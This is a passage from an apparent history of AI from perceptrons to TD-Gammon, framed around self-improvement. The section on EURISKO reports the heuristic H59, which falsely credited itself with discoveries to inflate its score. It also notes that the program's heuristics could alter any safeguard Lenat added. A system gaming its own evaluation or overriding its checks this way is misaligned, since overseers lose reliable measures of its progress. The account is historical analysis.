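While these forecasts circulated, Minsky and Seymour Papert examined the rival approach. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved mathematical limits on what Rosenblatt's machines could represent, however long they trained. The simplest function that a single unit with two inputs cannot represent is "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

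The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Each of the four possible inputs puts a condition on the weights.

| x₁ | x₂ | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. But the last row requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so Rosenblatt's rule will keep adjusting the weights forever.

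A second layer solves the problem. One middle unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 0.5, so it detects "at least one". Another outputs 1 if the sum is greater than 1.5, so it detects "both". A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is greater than 0.5, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

Minsky and Papert knew this. Their theorems covered perceptrons that already had a layer of fixed feature detectors, each connected to part of the image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark squares is odd, which is XOR extended to many inputs, only if at least one detector is connected to every square. The theorems did not establish what a network could do if training adjusted several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only a judgement that this extension would probably be sterile, and called for research to confirm or reject it.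 The obstacle at the time was training, because Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the right answer, and nobody had specified the right answers for the middle units.

Zhang blames the criticism for neural networks losing nearly a decade of funding. The criticism can't be the whole explanation, because a leading network project at the Stanford Research Institute had already run out of money in 1966. Historians still argue over how much the book mattered.

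### Combinatorial explosion

Symbolic programs were limited by combinatorial explosion, in which the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Their designers had seen this problem from the start. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a straightforward search through possible solutions is usually "enormously inefficient".

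Suppose a problem offers ten choices at every step and a computer can check a million sequences a second. It can check every six-step sequence in one second, but checking every twenty-step sequence would take more than three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could check every nine-step sequence in one second, only three steps more.

If a good heuristic rules out eight of the ten choices at each step, the same computer can search twenty steps in about a second. Without the heuristic, it would have to be a hundred trillion times faster to search that far in the same time. But even with the heuristic, forty steps take almost thirteen days, and sixty take more than 36,000 years. According to a textbook passage that Taylor & Francis reproduces, this is why GPS failed to scale beyond simple problems.

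A program of this kind that improved itself by doubling its speed would gain only one more step, and doubling its speed again would add only one more. The large gains came from new heuristics, and in this period people had to think of almost all of them.

### Dreyfus and his critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought better heuristics would not be enough. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people don't solve problems by searching through possibilities and discarding bad ones. A good chess player notices the promising part of the board before calculating anything. People also understand one another because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, and Dreyfus doubted anyone could write this background down as rules. Every rule applies only in suitable circumstances, so a program would need more rules to recognise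 those circumstances, and so on without end.

He also objected to the way researchers extrapolated from early successes. By their reasoning, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. An early success shows that a method can take the first step, but the method may be unable to take the next one.

In 1967 MIT's chess program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, who had belittled the chess programs of the time. The loss was embarrassing, but Dreyfus answered that he had been describing existing programs and had set no limit on future ones. Chess was also a poor test of his main argument, because its rules are explicit and a player needs almost no knowledge of ordinary life. In 1968 Papert published a rebuttal accusing Dreyfus of a series of fallacies.

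Minsky's view, quoted by Darrach, that the brain is "a computer that happens to be made out of meat" amounts to a more general reply. If the brain is a machine, then some machine can understand a story or a joke. That doesn't show that hand-written rules can do it, which was the claim Dreyfus attacked. Papert himself gave an example of the difficulty in the same article. He was trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and he needed a page of instructions to tell it that "Mary had a little lamb" doesn't mean she ate it for lunch.

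### The Lighthill report and the funding cuts

Funders had begun to lose patience by then. In 1966 a US government committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government ended its support, having spent about $20 million. In Britain the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence as a whole. In his report, which the council published in 1973, he concluded that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact once promised. He emphasised combinatorial explosion, arguing that methods that worked on toy problems would become impractically slow on real ones.

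John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, debated Lighthill on BBC television alongside Donald Michie and Richard Gregory. McCarthy later complained that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Minsky's 1961 paper shows that they had, but the problem remained unsolved. The British government ended support for AI research at most universities.

In the United States, the change was due as much to politics as to results. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Defense Department to fund only work with a military purpose, which was hard to claim for open-ended AI research. In 1974 ARPA, by then called DARPA, cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year for speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon. DARPA had hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, but the researchers' program understood only sentences with words in a particular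 order.

People now call the years from about 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the name. He found that membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. Funding cuts hit a few large laboratories, but the number of people working on AI kept growing. Funding is therefore an unreliable measure of how fast the field was advancing.

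### The period and the feedback loop

GPS was a step toward generality because it used one method for both logic and puzzles. It was still further from general human ability than that range suggests, because people had to translate each subject into symbols before the method could start. Simon's forecast for 1985 assumed that machines would do the translating too.

Machines contributed very little to improving AI. Finding a better proof of theorem 2.85 gave the Logic Theorist another theorem to use in later proofs, but it did not improve how the program searched. Lederberg's program-writing program came closer to improving AI, but it wrote programs for chemistry, not for AI research. Human researchers sped up their own work by inventing better tools, much as engineers use better chips to design new ones. These tools included list processing (programming with flexible chains of symbols) and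 time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once).

Hardly any self-improvement loop was running in this period, so we can't estimate r from the record. The closest evidence comes from improvements made by people. Researchers went from the Logic Theorist to GPS within a few years, then found that larger problems needed far more computing or far more hand-written knowledge. This suggests that the resources needed for symbolic search rise steeply, but it leaves open what would happen with a different method, or with machines that could invent their own heuristics.

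## Expert systems and a program that revised its own rules, 1975–1990

From the mid-1970s, much of the field responded to the combinatorial explosion by giving programs far more specialist knowledge. Douglas Lenat, a researcher at Stanford University, wanted a program to find new heuristics by itself. His program EURISKO applied its heuristics to one another and came closer to recursive self-improvement than any other well-known program of the period.

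### Rules taken from specialists

An expert system is a program that applies many rules obtained from specialists to problems in a narrow field. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, held that the power of such programs comes more from their knowledge than from their methods of reasoning. In 1965, he and Joshua Lederberg began an early example, DENDRAL, to work out the possible structures of chemical compounds. Lenat notes in *EURISKO* (1983) that DENDRAL often found omissions in the supposedly complete lists of such structures that chemists had published.

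Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. In plain English, one of its several hundred rules reads:

*If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

Gram-negative bacteria lose the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain, and anaerobic ones grow without oxygen. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a measure of a specialist's confidence in the conclusion on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

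MYCIN worked backward. To find out whether the organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions, either through other rules or by asking the doctor. It then multiplied the rule's certainty by that of its weakest condition. If all three conditions were certain, MYCIN recorded *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.6. If the doctor was only 0.8 sure that the organism was anaerobic, the result fell to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

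Suppose the conditions are certain, and another rule, based on where the infection started, supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.5. After the first rule, the conclusion is still 0.4 short of full certainty. The new evidence closes half of that gap:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The total is the same whichever rule is applied first, and it can't exceed 1. But the formula treats the two rules as separate evidence, so if both depend on the same laboratory result, MYCIN counts that result twice. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, calls the basis of such confidence estimates arbitrary.

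The method still worked well enough in a narrow field. In a 1979 study, eight specialists rated treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had proposed them. They judged 65 percent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care, partly because doctors had to type long answers at a terminal.

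### XCON and the cost of knowledge

Expert systems had their best-known success in business. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers as collections of parts, and orders often left out a cable or included parts that didn't fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON to complete each order and lay out its components. DEC began using the program in 1980. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

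Governments also invested. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme that cost about $400 million. Its engineers planned to build multiprocessor computers that would draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own.

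All these plans depended on getting knowledge out of people. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist with the mistakes. Specialists often couldn't state the rules they followed, and Feigenbaum considered this work the bottleneck of the whole approach. The rules were also expensive to maintain. By the late 1980s XCON had thousands of them, and DEC's staff had to change about half every year as the company introduced new products.

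Expert systems therefore improved only as fast as people could work on them. XCON helped configure computers, and programmers used some of those computers to write better software, but XCON did not help write its own rules.

### AM's discoveries in mathematics

Lenat's path to EURISKO began with his disappointment in a program he had written as a student, which perfectly reproduced another researcher's program but could do nothing else. He told the journalist George Johnson that having a specific target had made the task too easy. He chose mathematical research for his doctoral thesis, where a program could explore without a target.

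Lenat finished the program in 1976 and called it AM, for Automated Mathematician. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how about 250 heuristics guided AM through an agenda, a list of small tasks in order of priority, each with reasons for doing it. AM took the top task, ran the heuristics that applied and added any new tasks they suggested. Other heuristics rated each new concept, using clues such as the number of examples it had and its links to concepts that already had high ratings (*What makes a theorem interesting?*, 2026).

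AM reached numbers through lists. It generalised "equal lists" to "lists of the same size", then built an operation that replaced every element of a list with the same token, T. This turned any two lists of the same size into identical rows of Ts, which behave like the counting numbers. Union led to addition, and addition to multiplication. AM then used a heuristic for studying the inverse of an interesting operation to get from multiplication to divisors. Using another heuristic, for examining extreme cases, it found the numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes. Restricting addition to primes led it to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

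Mathematicians had known all this for centuries, but a program had apparently found it with simple methods and no instructions to look for it. A decade later, the computer scientist Ken Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define useless things, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat thought this happened because heuristics written for sets didn't suit numbers. He added some new ones by hand, which raised the share slightly. He reasoned that if AM could have written them itself, it might have kept finding good concepts.

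### How EURISKO changed its own heuristics

Lenat began EURISKO in 1976. It stored every concept as a "unit", a form with named slots for facts such as the concept's definition, its examples and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It stored heuristics in the same way, so a heuristic that could modify a mathematical concept could also modify another heuristic. Lenat describes one such episode:

1. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a good record, so the program added "generalise H12" to its agenda.
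2. H12 had a quick test of whether it might be relevant, which joined several conditions with "and". A heuristic replaced "and" with "or", creating a looser version of H12.
3. The looser version passed the quick test much more often but proved relevant no more often than before, so the program deleted it.
4. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It tried them out, kept records of the results, and permanently kept one that forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

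Good had called this learning of type II, in which a system improves its own method of improving. Testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped.

EURISKO could also edit some of its own program code. It had two tests for whether things are the same, a thorough one called EQUAL and a faster, stricter one called EQ. The program found how the two were related and substituted one for the other in parts of its code. Most of these changes were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements. Lenat had also hoped EURISKO would rewrite the code that controlled its main cycle of work, but every attempt produced bugs.

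### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's most famous results came from Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player in its national tournament had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and designing each ship involved about 50 decisions on matters such as armour, fuel and weapons. Lenat added 146 concepts to the program by hand and gave it a conventional starting fleet of about 20 large ships.

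The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the new version and an old one, and turned the differences between winner and loser into rules. It tested these rules against earlier battles and used the ones that passed to choose its next alterations. The first changes were random, but soon the rules favoured more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. According to Johnson, the program simulated about 10,000 battles in total.

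The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the opponent's 20 or so large ships sank about 15 of these in the first exchange of fire and lost five. When the opponent had one ship left, EURISKO still had 46. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. The program had adopted this design after a lifeboat survived many rounds of a simulated battle in which the rest of its fleet had sunk.

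The fleet won the tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour. One of its general rules, to choose a nearly extreme value for almost every feature of a design, still worked. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he withdrew.

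After about every 12 hours of EURISKO's running, Lenat deleted heuristics that he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit for the 1981 win "about 60/40%" between himself and the program, in his own favour, and added that neither could have won alone. The split is a guess, though Lenat was the person best placed to make one.

The wins also relied on quirks of the game. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that most of these discoveries had no use in real naval design. He thought lacking common sense had helped the program, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

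EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. The program had more success with three-dimensional computer circuits, another field people had hardly explored, where it found a simple device that performs two logical operations at once.

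### The heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it and at first couldn't see what it did so well. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rated heuristics partly by their discoveries, so H59's rating rose even though it had contributed nothing.

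Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent because EURISKO's heuristics could alter any of its code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small core that they couldn't change. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls heuristics like H59 parasitic because they captured the criterion used to score them. If a self-improving program can alter how its changes are judged, a rising score no longer shows that it is getting better. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the need for robust evaluation as a problem that AI systems still face.

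Another heuristic, itself machine-made, classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed the program to delete them. It was one of the first heuristics EURISKO deleted.

### Competing explanations of AM and EURISKO

Lenat and Brown recalled in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that treating heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore had seemed straightforward. The work took years, and they concluded that the fit between a subject and the language describing it mattered more than they had realised.

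AM wrote its concepts in the programming language Lisp, which can express simple mathematical ideas very briefly. The definition of "a set of sets", for example, checks that a thing and each of its elements are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" defines a list of lists, which also makes sense. Small, almost blind changes to AM's concepts therefore often produced other meaningful concepts. As the concepts became more elaborate, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and most small changes to them produced nonsense.

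Heuristics were harder to revise through small changes, because some of their conditions and actions took up more than a page of Lisp. Over six years, Lenat split them into many specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes worked again. EURISKO found some of the new slots itself, but people did most of the redesign.

Critics doubted how much AM had done by itself. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. In a reply, Lenat conceded that parts of his thesis were sloppy and that AM's code had about 150 separate rules, while the thesis listed over 240. Haase pointed out that Lenat, not AM, had named the rows of Ts "Numbers". The procedure that produced them ran only once. It could recognise only a few ways of grouping lists, and a row of identical Ts had no further structure for it to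 work on. Haase concluded that a discovery program stalls unless it can use its own discoveries as material for the next ones.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of the explanations. In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), he suggested that AM's basic operations produced so many interesting concepts that heuristics hardly mattered. As evidence he cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, that applied similar operations by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. If he was right, AM's success was weak evidence of the power of heuristics, and even weaker evidence of what better ones would achieve. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) is more favorable to Lenat and credits him with showing that people can write down heuristics for mathematical discovery in a form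 a program can use.

For decades outsiders couldn't run EURISKO to settle the matter, because Lenat kept its code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame (2023) reports finding both programs in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death that year. EURISKO now runs on a revived version of its original software environment.

### From EURISKO to Cyc

Lenat came to a different conclusion about what had held his programs back. In a 1987 paper that Dietterich quotes, he and Feigenbaum wrote that a program needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. They ruled out computer time and the need to learn new representations as the limit. A few years earlier, Lenat had counted the lack of everyday knowledge as an advantage in Traveller, but that advantage depended on a game with exact rules and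 a simulator that could show at once whether an odd idea worked.

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. According to White_Flame, he originally intended it as a knowledge assistant to EURISKO. Lenat hoped that once a program knew enough, it could learn the rest by reading and experiment. Expert systems needed everyday knowledge too. Lenat liked to use the example of a skin-disease diagnosis program that receives a description of a rusty car and concludes that the car has measles.

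In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had taken well over 1,000 person-years and had about 24.5 million rules and assertions, most of them written by people. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from Lenat's two projects.

### EURISKO as a test of self-improvement

EURISKO improved some of the heuristics it used to improve itself. H12's failure led to a lasting rule about how to change other rules, and a few of the program's edits to its own code made it faster. Of the programs described so far, it is the one that most plausibly did part of the work of improving AI. It was also more general than an expert system, since it worked on fleets, circuits, mathematics and simulated evolution, but people had to describe each subject before it could start.

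It is much less clear whether the loop could have kept going. Lenat deleted bad heuristics and redesigned the slots, so human work supported most of the progress. Estimating r would require knowing whether each heuristic made the next easier to find, which a total such as 11 heuristics in 500 hours doesn't show. Testing heuristics took a lot of resources, which suggests that improvement at this level was slow. The program's victories over human players don't show that the loop was accelerating. It also ran on 1980s computers with little knowledge, so it can't show that every such loop will fade.

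### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth summer study, wrote in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that Lenat had not yet been able to get EURISKO to devise good heuristics for itself. He added that Newell and Simon had failed to get GPS to improve its own methods. A machine that could usefully improve its own methods was one of his seven milestones.

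| Milestone | Description | Solomonoff's timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer study | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine near human level in the fields it was designed for | A few years after C and D |
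| F | A machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years more |

Solomonoff then did what Good had not done and put the acceleration into equations. He assumed that AI researchers would make computing cheaper, and that cheaper computing would buy more AI researchers:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = k · c

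Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the human community set at 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy research capacity equal to that of the whole human community. The constant k, about 0.173, makes computing power per dollar double every four years if c stays at 1. If c reaches 2, it doubles every two years, so the next artificial researchers cost less and arrive sooner.

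For any positive R, the equations make c infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years if R = 1, 11.11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.51 years if R = 0.01. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore delays the "infinity point" by only about 17 years.

To apply the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point in about 2036. Solomonoff did not expect a literal infinity, since infinities usually mean that the equations have broken down. But he thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those 11 years, and he compared the effect to a century of inventions arriving in a single year.

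The result depends on the second equation, in which twice as many researchers produce twice the rate of progress, no matter how much they have already discovered. In the feedback model, this means β is 0. Solomonoff argued that progress would continue because it had before, when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors, but he admitted that relying on undiscovered technologies was a matter of faith. The historical record fits his equation poorly. The number of people working on chips had grown greatly over those decades without a matching fall in the doubling time, which suggests that each doubling took more work than the last.

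### The market collapses

Solomonoff thought that a general theory, milestone B, was the main bottleneck, and he complained that the commercial success of expert systems was drawing bright students away from it. By then, companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI, much of it on expert systems and on Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp.

The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same programs. Many companies also found their expert systems costly to maintain and prone to absurd mistakes outside their narrow fields. Investors stopped funding AI start-ups, and in the late 1980s DARPA cut much of its AI spending. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ended in 1992, produced working parallel computers but not the machines its planners had described, which were supposed to converse and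 reason.

The number of people in the field kept growing in the 1970s despite the cuts. But according to Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. Companies continued to automate decisions with hand-written rules, but in the 1990s they called the technique "business logic".

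## From hand-written rules to learning from data, 1986–2011

Expert systems were expensive because people had to write and maintain every rule. During the 1980s a few laboratories were already using machine learning instead. By 2011 machine learning dominated translation and the recognition of speech and handwriting.

### Backpropagation

Rosenblatt's rule could not train the middle units of a neural network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained them by working backward from the error at the output. According to Zhang, Paul Werbos had devised a version of backpropagation in 1974, but it attracted little attention at the time.

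The method needs a smoother kind of unit. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect. Rumelhart and his co-authors replaced the jump with a curve:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus an adjustable constant, the bias. The output y is 0.5 when x is 0, approaches 1 as x becomes very large, and approaches 0 as x becomes very negative.

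XOR is a good test because no single perceptron unit can compute it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams give a solution with one middle, or "hidden", unit in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. The hidden unit turns on only if both inputs are on. Each input adds 1 directly to the output unit's total when on, and the hidden unit subtracts 2 when on. The output unit turns on if its total is above 0.5.

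| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

People chose those weights. The same layout with smooth units can illustrate how training would adjust them. Both weights into the hidden unit start at 1, and its bias starts at −1. The output unit starts with a bias of 0, a weight of 1 from each input and a weight of −2 from the hidden unit. In the training example, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the right answer is 1.

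1. The hidden unit's total is 1 − 1 = 0, so it outputs 0.5. The output unit's total is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so it also outputs 0.5, which is too low.
2. The output unit's error signal is the shortfall multiplied by the slope of the curve, y(1 − y). That gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.
3. The hidden unit's error signal is the output unit's signal, multiplied by the weight that connects them and by the hidden unit's own slope: 0.125 × (−2) × 0.25 = −0.0625. The sign is negative because this unit holds the output down, so it should be less active.
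4. Each weight changes by the learning rate, times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the input it carries. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from x₁ to the hidden unit changes by 0.5 × (−0.0625) × 1 = −0.03125, from 1 to 0.96875.

Once all the weights and biases have changed this way, the output for this example rises from 0.5 to about 0.54. In one experiment that Rumelhart and colleagues describe, a network with this layout learned XOR after 558 passes through the four cases. Its solution was roughly a mirror image of the one in the table, with a hidden unit that turned on when neither input was on. Backpropagation can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, but this happened only twice in hundreds of attempts at XOR.

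Another experiment used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, which together contained 104 facts such as who is whose aunt. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of the facts, and it got the other four right. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about who was related to whom. Some hidden units nevertheless came to represent a person's generation, nationality or branch of the family. Samuel had known of no satisfactory way to make his checkers program invent its own features, but this network invented features through a general training procedure, though on a tiny problem.

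### Speech and translation

In the 1970s most researchers who worked on language believed that a program needed a lot of knowledge about the world. They liked to compare "Time flies like an arrow" with "Fruit flies like a banana". To identify which "flies" is a verb, a program apparently needs the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Fred Jelinek, who led a speech group at IBM, joked that its system got better every time he fired a linguist. The group did without knowledge about the world, according to Communications of the ACM.

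Given a recorded sound S, the program looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(S | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone who says W will produce that sound, which the program estimated from recordings. The second is the probability that someone would say W at all, which it estimated by counting words in a large body of text.

Suppose a sound fits "the mail arrived" and "the male arrived" equally well. In the text, "mail" follows 0.2 percent of all uses of "the", and "arrived" follows 4 percent of all uses of "mail". Multiplying the two gives 0.00008. If the corresponding figures for "male" are both 0.1 percent, the product is 0.000001, so the program chooses "mail", which is 80 times as likely. Nobody has to write a rule for choosing between the two words. The IBM group used a hidden Markov model, which treats the sounds as evidence of a hidden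 sequence of states and gives each step from one state to the next a probability.

Large bodies of machine-readable text were rare. IBM's best one came from the antitrust cases it had defended, for which it had transcribed 100 million words of documents. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence.

In the late 1980s IBM extended the approach to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. Nobody had marked which word translated which, so the program began by treating every pairing within a matched pair of sentences as equally likely. If "the house" appears beside "la maison" and "the flower" beside "la fleur", then "the" and "la" occur together twice and the other pairs only once. That raises the estimate for "the" and "la", which leaves "maison" as the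 likely partner of "house". The program then recounted with the new estimates and used the new counts to improve the estimates again. The gains from repeating this levelled off because the collection of sentences stayed the same.

Statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammars in mainstream language research by about 1992. By the end of the decade, people could buy software that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer, but nobody could trace its answers back to a rule, as they could with MYCIN's. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks of 1988 had brought probability into AI while keeping explicit links between causes and evidence. He later dismissed the newer systems as "just fitting a curve to data".

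### Support vector machines and the second decline of neural networks

Neural networks also found practical use in these years. Bell Labs trained them to read handwritten digits supplied by the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR built the technology into machines that read cheques. But neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

One reason is that backpropagation can leave the early layers of a deep network almost untrained. At every layer it multiplies the error signal by the slope y(1 − y), which is never more than 0.25. Along a path of connections with weights no larger than 1, the signal loses at least three quarters of its strength per layer, so less than a thousandth is left after five layers. Zhang writes that a network with many layers could need millions of iterations. Few groups had enough computing power or labelled examples for that.

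In the early 1990s, Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Labs developed the support vector machine, which avoided some of these problems. It finds the boundary between two classes of examples with the widest gap on both sides. Only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine its position. For curved boundaries, the method calculates as if each example had extra inputs, such as products of the original ones. With x₁x₂ as a third input, XOR no longer requires a hidden layer, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise. Training also can't get stuck at a poor solution, since for any given settings every local optimum is as good as the best one. On standard collections of digits, support vector machines did about as well as the best neural networks.

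For harder images, people usually still had to decide what a program should measure. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) gives the example of recognising a face by its nose, which is hard to describe in terms of pixels because its appearance changes with shadows and the angle of view.

### Shared data and scored competitions

DARPA had been disappointed by the speech research it funded in the 1970s. When it returned to the subject in the mid-1980s, it had the groups it funded work on the same recordings, and a government standards institute scored their programs on speech that was new to them. Officials could now see whether the research was lowering error rates. The arrangement favoured programs that learned from data, because a team could retrain such a program whenever new data arrived, while a team with hand-written rules had to revise them by hand.

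Scored competitions spread to text search, translation and image recognition. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software. Most of the improvement came in the first year, when the leading team reached 8.43 percent. The best result after two years was 9.44 percent, and it took a merger of rival teams to reach 10.06 percent in 2009.

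Cheaper processors and storage let ordinary laboratories run methods that had once required a mainframe, and the web supplied far more text than IBM's legal files. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several simple programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too". The programs were still improving at a billion words, but each roughly equal gain in accuracy required ten times as much text.

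### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built a neural network that taught itself backgammon. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) explains that looking far ahead was impractical because the dice can fall in 21 ways and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so the number of possibilities grows several hundredfold with every turn. A strong program therefore has to judge a position well without looking far ahead.

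TD-Gammon estimated how likely each side was to win from a given position. After every move, it adjusted each weight w according to the temporal-difference rule:

change in w = α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Yₜ is the estimate for the current position and Yₜ₊₁ the estimate for the next one. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Backpropagation calculates g, which measures how strongly the estimate for a position depends on the weight. Suppose the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move. The earlier estimate was probably too low, so the rule raises it. With λ = 0.5, the rule adjusts the estimate for the position one move further back half as strongly, and the one before that a quarter as strongly. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

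Like Samuel's checkers program, TD-Gammon was trained to match a later, better-informed score, but it also had hidden units that could form their own features. It began with random weights and played both sides. Its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. It learned basic tactics within a few thousand games and subtler ideas after tens of thousands.

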